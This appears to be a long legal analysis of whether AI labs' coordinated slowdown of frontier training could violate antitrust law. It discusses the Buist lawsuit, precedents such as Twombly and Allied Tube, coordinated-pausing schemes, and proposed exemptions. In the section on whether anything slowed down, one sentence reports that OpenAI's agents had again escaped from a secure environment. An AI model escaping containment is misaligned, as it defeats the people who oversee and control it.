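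That inference is rather harsh. A company that asks whether a plan is legal may simply want to obey the law, and companies would ask less often if judges held the question against them. The quotations also fall short of what the plaintiffs need to show. Amodei wanted a waiver for conversations. Altman welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, then said that OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption. He could easily have meant tests and audits, which need not slow training.

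### Plaintiffs who do not dispute the danger

The plaintiffs accept that any of the four companies may slow down alone for safety. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They object to the "shortcut" by which, they say, the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

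This is very close to the line Justice Stevens drew in the engineers' case, where each engineer could refuse to quote a fee but the profession could not refuse together. It also suits the plaintiffs tactically. If they called the safety concerns fake, the labs could respond by showing a jury months of frightening test results. Because they don't dispute the concerns, they can argue that the results are irrelevant and ask the judge to exclude them, as the trial judge in *Socony* excluded much of the oil companies' evidence.

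The plaintiffs have not conceded, however, that the labs are selfless. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful for-profit technology companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs argue that a competitive market allows for both responsibility and genuine progress. This safety argument relies on customers and rivals to keep each company honest, so it is weakest for dangers that fall mostly on third parties.

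Whether the safety motive matters will depend largely on which legal test the court applies. Plaintiffs usually challenge this sort of horizontal agreement to slow improvement under the per se rule, by describing it as an output restriction. But the *Buist* plaintiffs also argue that an agreement to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers, which they would have to prove under the rule of reason. Only the rule of reason would let the labs offer a justification, and the engineers' case would still be an obstacle to one based on safety.

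### Did the labs agree to anything?

The labs have a simpler defence, which is that they never made the agreement that section 1 requires.

The leading case on what a complaint must contain is *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2007). Telephone and internet customers sued the regional companies that had inherited the Bell monopoly. The companies had mostly stayed out of one another's territories, and the customers alleged that they had agreed to do so. The Court held that the complaint was too weak to proceed. Competitors often behave alike for separate reasons, so plaintiffs must state facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely conceivable. Each Bell company was used to having its region to itself and had enough reason of its own not to enter the others' regions.

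The customers in *Twombly* also relied on an executive's public remark that sounds like a confession. Richard Notebaert, the head of one of the companies, had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might bring in a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Court looked at the full articles the customers had quoted and found that Notebaert had also given ordinary business reasons for staying out, including unstable regulation. The labs would want a judge to read their executives' statements in the same way.

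The plaintiffs in *Buist* start from a better position than the telephone customers did. One competitor openly proposed coordination on the pace of development, three others welcomed the proposal the same day, and OpenAI's policy chief said that three of the companies had already been talking for weeks. But the plaintiffs don't have a clear statement of what anyone agreed to do. Musk's "Dario is right" could refer to the danger, to outside evaluators or to the pace of development. Altman told his employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down, which is not a promise to a rival. The weeks of talks could have been about safety tests that raise no antitrust concerns.

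The plaintiffs could find more help in *Interstate Circuit v. United States*, a 1939 case about cinemas in Texas. The manager of two cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all their names at the top, asking them to stop supplying their best films to later-run cinemas that charged less than 25 cents or showed double features. Nobody produced evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with one another. The U.S. Supreme Court still allowed the trial judge to infer an agreement, because each distributor went along with the request knowing that the others had received it. A distributor that acted alone would have risked losing business.

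Amodei's essay resembles that letter in some ways. It was an open invitation to the companies of named rivals, and everyone could see who responded. The July statement also helps the plaintiffs, because it suggests that slowing down alone would be against a lab's interest. If all four companies did slow down, a judge could reasonably suspect that they had done so together. But the Texas distributors changed their contracts after receiving the letter. Without a comparable change in the labs' conduct, the plaintiffs have only an invitation and some approving responses.

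The July statement is weaker evidence of an agreement. Individual employees signed it, and they asked the government to act, which competitors can generally do together without breaking antitrust law. Axios reported on July 30 that Altman had said the day before that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. A discussion with rival labs would help the plaintiffs far more than one with officials or his own staff.

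The evidence also differs between the defendants. Lehane mentioned Anthropic and Google DeepMind but, in Stan's account, not SpaceXAI. The case against SpaceXAI therefore depends more on what Musk posted, and a judge could dismiss it while letting the rest of the lawsuit continue.

In the European Union, a challenger would not have to prove a complete agreement, because Article 101 also covers a "concerted practice", in which competitors knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The Dutch mobile phone case concerned such a practice, and a single meeting could be enough to establish one. The three labs' weeks of contact would matter more in the EU than the endorsements on social media, but a challenger would still have to show that the contacts concerned the pace of development.

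The labs' best defence in *Buist* is that there was no plausible agreement between them. If a judge accepts this, the case will end without a ruling on whether fear of a catastrophe can justify such an agreement. The labs have good reason to prefer that result, because arguing that a slowdown was necessary comes close to admitting that they agreed on it.

### Has anything slowed down?

Under the per se rule, the plaintiffs could prove a violation without showing that the labs slowed down, since *Socony* treats the agreement itself as the offence. They would need to show a slowdown to collect damages, because private plaintiffs can recover only for a loss they have suffered. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so the request for one is the more promising part of the case.

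The plaintiffs filed on September 18, six days after the alleged offer and acceptance. Training and testing a frontier model takes much longer than that, so a decision to slow down on September 12 could hardly have delayed a release by the time they filed. The plaintiffs also date the coordination to July, which allows more time for a delay, but they then have to rely on the weaker evidence from that month.

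Suppose that without an agreement, a lab would release a better model every four months. A $20 monthly subscription buys 40 useful tasks a month with the first model, 50 with the second, and 60 with the third. Under the agreement, the lab releases a better model only every six months.

| Months | Tasks a month without the agreement | Tasks a month with it | Total tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
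| 5–6 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 7–8 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 9–12 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Over the year, the subscriber pays $240 and gets 540 tasks instead of 600, a loss of 10 percent. She loses nothing in the first four months, so a subscriber who sued then might be right about the agreement and still have no damages to claim.

The labs' conduct during the autumn helps the plaintiffs only a little. Anthropic disclosed in November that it had delayed its own training. OpenAI said in late September that it was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure environment, according to a headline alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). An escape is a good reason for a company to stop training whatever its rivals do. The plaintiffs say they do not object to such independent decisions, so they would have to connect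 a particular delay to the alleged agreement.

Slower improvement does seem to be the right kind of injury. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs must have suffered the kind of harm that the antitrust laws exist to prevent. The bowling alley owners lost because they were complaining about stronger competition from a rival. The subscribers are customers complaining about weaker competition, and paying the same price for a worse product is a common way for customers to be harmed by it. The Justice Department made a similar assumption about delayed pollution devices in 1969.

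The size of the loss would be much harder to prove. Someone who bought a car with a smaller engine can compare it with the larger one, but nobody can examine a model that a lab never trained. The labs would also argue that subscribers' losses differ too much for one lawsuit to cover them all.

### Suspicion in Washington

Federal officials have been more skeptical than the plaintiffs of the labs' stated motives. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development.

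The two requests are in tension. If Congress set limits on development, the labs could obey them without an exemption, whereas an exemption would let the labs set the limits themselves. The labs could answer that legislation takes years and they need an exemption in the meantime, but an official who suspected a cartel would not find that very reassuring.

Ferguson's doubts about the labs' sincerity probably matter more to the FTC's choices than to a court's ruling. Labs that convinced him would still face the precedents from the FTC's cases against the dentists and the trial lawyers. But the FTC has to decide which agreements to investigate and whether to give a company informal reassurance, and sincerity could easily affect both decisions.

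The Trump administration's objection concerns rivals as much as customers. The administration called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects an established company from competitors. The companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei described in September.

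The "moat-digging" criticism is only partly convincing when applied to a halt. If only the four leading labs stopped training, the halt would help smaller developers by giving them time to catch up. The criticism fits shared safety standards better, because the leaders could write standards that a newcomer could not afford to meet. It would also fit a halt that somehow bound companies outside the agreement, or one timed to begin just after the leaders had released their best models.

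President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. Huamani reports that Trump called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders would want rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". On September 19 he said he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details. His administration had repeatedly said it wanted American labs to stay ahead of Chinese ones. An official who thinks the country is in a race has reason to oppose a slowdown even if the labs proposing it are all sincere.

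Congress looks no easier for the labs. US judges have repeatedly told defendants to take their worthy reasons there. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for the labs, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Hawley is only one senator, but the labs may hear similar answers from others.

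Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse, but they presented their October 7 Washington Monthly article as a guide to structuring safety talks between the labs until "real leadership" arrived in Washington. Like the administration, they are suspicious of the labs' request, but they want the government to take charge of AI safety, while Trump had rejected calls for it to do so.

### Do the labs need a waiver?

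The labs' leaders themselves disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei asked the government only to permit the labs' discussions, not to take part in them. He argued that labs may have to reveal technical plans to compare dangerous capabilities or security failures, and that their lawyers may forbid even useful conversations if nobody can say in advance which ones are legal. Altman thought the work could begin without an exemption.

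Both positions are reasonable for sharing test methods and reporting incidents, but neither covers a halt. A waiver for conversations would let the labs discuss why they should all stop training, but it would not cover a promise to stop.

Antitrust specialists seem to share the officials' dislike of exemptions, though not always their suspicion of the labs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, collects answers from experts across the political spectrum. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and asked them how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities for safety. They could answer either that existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a naked restraint, or that the firms need an exemption or official guidance.

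The Chamber published seven unnamed answers, so they show the range of expert opinion better than its balance. Two respondents wanted nothing new. One thought a standards-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. The other preferred regulation in advance, because the major developers had "already proven" they lacked the incentives to keep their models safe.

The most common answer was to oppose an exemption but welcome guidance from the agencies. One expert who took this view thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another opposed an exemption because they doubted Congress would write a coherent one, and wished they had more confidence in the current agencies. The only respondent open to an exemption would have accepted guidance instead.

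One expert objected to the first option as the Chamber had worded it. If competition may give way as far as safety requires, the expert argued, agencies and judges will have to weigh harm to competition against a different kind of benefit. The expert thought that the engineers' case arguably ruled out such weighing and that agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise for it. The expert also argued that once agencies accepted safety as a justification, other companies would ask them to accept whatever social or economic aim was popular at the time.

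The objection is good, and the more relaxed answers do not really address it. It is easy to be confident in the rule of reason when the labs are sharing a test for dangerous models, since the test may help them make better products and leaves each free to compete. A halt does neither, and its main benefit would be of a kind that this expert doubts judges are allowed to weigh.

The same expert preferred guidance to a statute because officials can amend or withdraw it when the technology changes. That flexibility is also a weakness for a lab considering a halt. The lab would give up months of training in reliance on a permission that later officials could withdraw and that its customers could ignore from the start.

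## Which designs of a halt would be treated differently?

A halt most resembles a crisis cartel when the labs simply promise one another to stop training. They could instead change which models they stop training, who decides when to stop, or whether they promise one another anything. A court would probably give these changes more weight than a good motive.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* offers the most developed alternative. Felstead sets out its five steps, which would work like this if four labs, A to D, adopted the scheme:

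1. Evaluators test each lab's frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Lab A's new model fails because it gives real help with designing a pathogen. Lab A stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other labs hear of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers study the capability, and the labs add safeguards.
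5. The labs resume work only once they reach set safety thresholds.

This design is narrower than stopping every large training run, because the labs can keep competing to build models that don't have the problem. How much narrower depends on how "similar" is defined. Frontier models are general-purpose systems that labs train in much the same way, so if every model that had learned from biology papers counted as similar, the scheme would stop nearly all frontier work.

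### Who makes the labs stop?

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges a lab to stop.

| Version | Do the labs agree with one another? | Who decides that a lab must stop? | How close is it to a naked restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No, if each really decides alone | The lab, under public pressure | Not close |
| Pausing agreement | Yes, by contract | The labs in advance, with a third party running the tests | Very close |
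| Shared auditor | Formally only with the auditor, but probably yes in effect | The auditor, under terms the labs accept | Fairly close |
| Legal duty | No | Legislators or regulators | Not a private restraint |

Felstead sees little antitrust risk in voluntary pausing, because section 1 requires an agreement. The third step is the weak point, because if Lab A tells its rivals privately that its model has failed, they also learn that A's next release will be late. If they all then pause, a US judge might infer an agreement, and an EU judge might find a concerted practice after a single exchange. Lab A could reduce this risk by publishing a warning that describes the danger but omits A's release plans.

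A voluntary promise can also become an agreement later. OpenAI's charter says the company will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the charter says OpenAI will work out the details in "case-by-case agreements".

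A formal pausing agreement is much closer to the cement makers' plan. The labs would sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell one another about failures, and to stop certain work until they reached the thresholds. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn this agreement as per se illegal, whatever the tests had shown.

In the shared-auditor version, each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor. The lab promises to stop if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another lab's model has failed. Felstead finds this more defensible, especially if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no discretion. He thinks the labs could then make a respectable argument for the rule of reason, by analogy with products that competitors can offer only by coordinating, although a lab can train a model without coordinating.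 Separate contracts would do little to hide the coordination between labs, since few labs would sign unless they knew that the others were signing too.

The main legal problem with this version, as Felstead notes, is that one lab's failure suppresses another lab's output. The labs could avoid this by having the auditor test B's model for the same danger when A's model failed, and requiring B to stop only if its own model failed too. Customers would then lose only models that had proved dangerous. This would be somewhat less safe, because B would keep training while it waited for the result. The labs would still have an agreement, but it would resemble a common safety standard more than a joint halt.

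### Why a reliable halt is easy to prove

In his June 2026 article, Felstead points out that a halt is more likely to hold if the labs commit to it, notify one another, verify that the others have stopped and punish any lab that defects. All of these features are also evidence that the labs made an agreement and of what they agreed to do, a difficulty that better drafting cannot remove.

If the labs signed a contract under which inspectors visited each lab's data centres every week and any lab that restarted early had to pay the others $1 billion, they could not plausibly claim that each had decided alone to stop. Subscribers challenging this halt could attach the contract to their complaint, whereas the subscribers in *Buist* have to piece together an agreement from essays and social media posts.

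The labs would gain little by keeping the arrangement vague. Each would doubt that the others had stopped, and so would have good reason to keep training. Informality also did not protect the oil companies in *Socony* from liability. A written agreement would at least give officials something definite to review. To reduce their legal risk, the labs would have to change what they promise or get a public authority to make the decision.

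### Safety standards and the steel makers' votes

The labs could instead agree on a safety standard that every new frontier model must meet. A lab that met the standard could keep training, so the labs would still compete.

The main warning about such standards comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical wiring code that many state and local governments adopt as law. A manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic conduit, which carries wires through walls and floors. Nearly all conduit at the time was steel. There was some scientific reason to worry that burning plastic would release toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, but one of the association's professional panels approved the proposal. The proposal then needed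 only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, planned with other steel companies to pack the meeting. Together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

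The plastic manufacturer sued, and a jury applying the rule of reason awarded it $3.8 million in damages before tripling. The jury also found that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. Allied argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which competitors may do together. The Court rejected this argument 7 to 2, because companies with a financial interest had used their votes to set a private standard. The association approved plastic conduit for all buildings in 1987.

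Justice Brennan wrote that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Most lower courts nevertheless apply the rule of reason to such agreements because standards can benefit competition. Brennan said safety standards can do so when they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and the procedures keep members with commercial interests from biasing the result. The case was about immunity, so the Court did not decide how to judge a standard that met these conditions.

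A committee of the leading labs would not meet them. The labs could set a training limit just above their own latest models and just below what a challenger needed to catch up. They could also write a standard that only their own safety methods satisfied. It would be safer for the labs to present evidence and let independent experts decide. Brennan noted that many standards bodies consist of people with expertise and no economic interest in suppressing competition. Such people may be hard to find in AI, because many who understand frontier training work for the labs or own shares in them.

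Enforcing a shared standard raises Felstead's difficulty again. The Court observed that competitors who act together to enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than those who only agree on one. If the labs persuaded cloud companies not to rent chips to a developer that ignored their standard, their conduct would start to look like a boycott.

The content of the standard matters as much as the procedure. A standard that required proof of safety no lab could yet provide would stop all frontier training, and a judge would have good reason to treat it as a halt.

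### A promise by engineers

The engineers who build the models could make the promise instead of their employers. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, suggests that a professional body could prohibit its members from building unsafe AI, much as medical codes prohibit doctors from using unscientific treatments.

He relies partly on a footnote in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar*, a 1975 case in which the Supreme Court struck down minimum fees for lawyers. The Court said that the "public service aspect" of a profession might require judges to treat some of its practices differently from those of an ordinary business. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), it required a full inquiry into dentists' restrictions on advertising low prices, because patients cannot easily judge what a dentist offers. From these and related cases, O'Keefe derives three conditions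 for avoiding the per se rule:

- A professional body issues the rule.
- The rule does not directly affect price or the level of output.
- The rule tries to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire.

Engineers belong to a recognised profession and know far more than their customers about whether a model is safe, so the first and third conditions look achievable. The second is harder to meet. O'Keefe argues that a rule against making a defective product sets no output level, and that refusing to make something at all differs from making less of it to raise the price. This argument works fairly well for a ban on models that fail a safety test, but poorly for a six-month stop on all frontier training, because the stop would also cover safe models and could support the price of models already on sale.

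O'Keefe claims only that there is a plausible argument for judging such a rule under the rule of reason, not that the rule would be legal. He also says that the danger unsafe AI poses to the public is not the relevant market failure, because the benefits to competition must reach consumers. The professional body would therefore have to defend its rule mainly as protection for people who buy AI, although most supporters of a halt want to protect everyone else.

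His closest precedent is *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, a 1983 appeals court decision. The association's code of ethics told doctors not to associate professionally with people who rejected scientific methods, and the association applied this rule to chiropractors. The court declined to treat the rule as per se illegal because the doctors' concern for science raised "questions of sufficient delicacy and novelty", but the association later lost under the rule of reason.

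O'Keefe also thinks it helps that the engineers arguably have no financial interest in the rule. That is doubtful if a lab pays its engineers partly in shares. There is no obvious body to issue the rule. Signing the July 2026 statement on pacing did not subject lab employees to a code of ethics or to anyone who could discipline them. If such a body existed, a lab could still hire engineers who had not joined it.

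### Orders and exemptions

Governments can offer the labs more protection than any private design can. In the Law360 article *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that the labs already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Few of them would cover a halt.

A statute ordering the labs to stop would fully protect a halt, but only to the extent the statute required it. If the labs agreed to stop a month earlier, or for longer, that would be a private agreement without the statute's protection. The labs could safely campaign together for the statute. In *Allied Tube*, the Court said that the steel companies could lobby governments and run publicity campaigns "with full antitrust immunity".

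Congress could also pass a statute letting the industry write its own rules under federal supervision. An article in Lawfare proposes this model, which US financial regulators have used for decades through bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Without such a statute, a self-regulatory body would face the same antitrust risks as any other group of competitors. The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust as the main legal limit on private governance of AI, and recommends transparent procedures and limited information sharing.

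Narrower exemptions are easier to draft. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bipartisan bill in July to exempt labs that share information about threats. A 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead supports, would exempt the exchange of "information or assistance" for preventing or investigating frontier risks. The draft follows a 2015 law that lets companies share warnings about cyberattacks. These exemptions could protect A's warning to the other labs about its model, but probably not a promise by all of them to stop training.

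The Defense Production Act might go further. Section 708 lets the president consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that "help provide for the national defense". Companies may then have a defence to antitrust claims over what they do to develop or carry out such an agreement. Of the existing US routes, this one comes closest to protecting a halt, though Felstead mentions it only as a subject for future work. Someone would have to explain how making fewer advanced models helped national defence. President Trump, whose administration wanted American labs to stay ahead of Chinese ones, seemed unlikely to approve a halt on that basis. Even his approval would not protect the labs under EU law.

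### Joint research and review letters

US judges and officials are more lenient towards a restriction that a productive joint project needs. Suppose four labs each lend a third of their chips for six months to a project on detecting dangerous models. They would have fewer chips for training, but none would have promised to train less, and the project might produce a tool that no lab could have built alone. If they also promised to stop training, they would have to show that the project depended on that promise, which would be difficult if the researchers could develop the tool while training continued.

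The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts to carry out joint research, testing or production. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss. For the million subscribers in the earlier example, that would reduce the claim for a six-month delay from $72 million to $24 million. The Act similarly protects standards organisations in their work on standards.

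A joint test for dangerous models would probably qualify, but a bare halt would not, because labs that simply stop work are not carrying out joint research. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and it generally excludes restrictions on their other research unless these are needed to protect confidential information. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) proposes amending the Act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

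The labs could also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, like the one pork producers received in 2020. The department generally replies that it does not presently intend to sue, declines to state its intentions, or says it will sue. Felstead suggested in 2025 that labs might not have asked because a refusal to state intentions would leave them more uncertain than before. Several of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 still recommended these letters, and one stressed that replies should be prompt.

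A letter would suit a shared test or an auditor that stops only the model that failed, because the labs could describe either in detail and officials could see what competition remained. If the labs proposed a broad halt, the department would be more likely to refuse the request or threaten to sue.

### The agencies' unfinished guidance

General guidelines could reduce the need for individual letters. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They included "safety zones" for agreements that were very unlikely to harm competition. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and another covered joint research that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. A halt among the leading labs would probably have qualified for neither, since it would need to include most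 of the developers able to create the danger.

On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a public inquiry into guidance to replace what they had withdrawn. In the Justice Department's announcement, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies asked which topics, technologies and business models needed guidance, and accepted comments until April 24.

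Several commenters wanted clearer protection for safety work. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, wanted the agencies to restore the 20 percent zone and add a 25 percent zone for joint research. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, proposed protecting common safety tests, incident reporting and technical standards. But he would exclude "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation", so a bare halt would not be protected.

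The inquiry does not appear to have produced new guidelines by mid-November. On July 1, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the old ones. In September, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Felstead hopes that any new guidelines will explain when a pausing arrangement would be judged under the rule of reason. Guidelines of the kind Abbott proposed would make it easier for a lab's lawyers to approve shared tests and standards, but the lawyers would still have to advise against a simple promise to stop.
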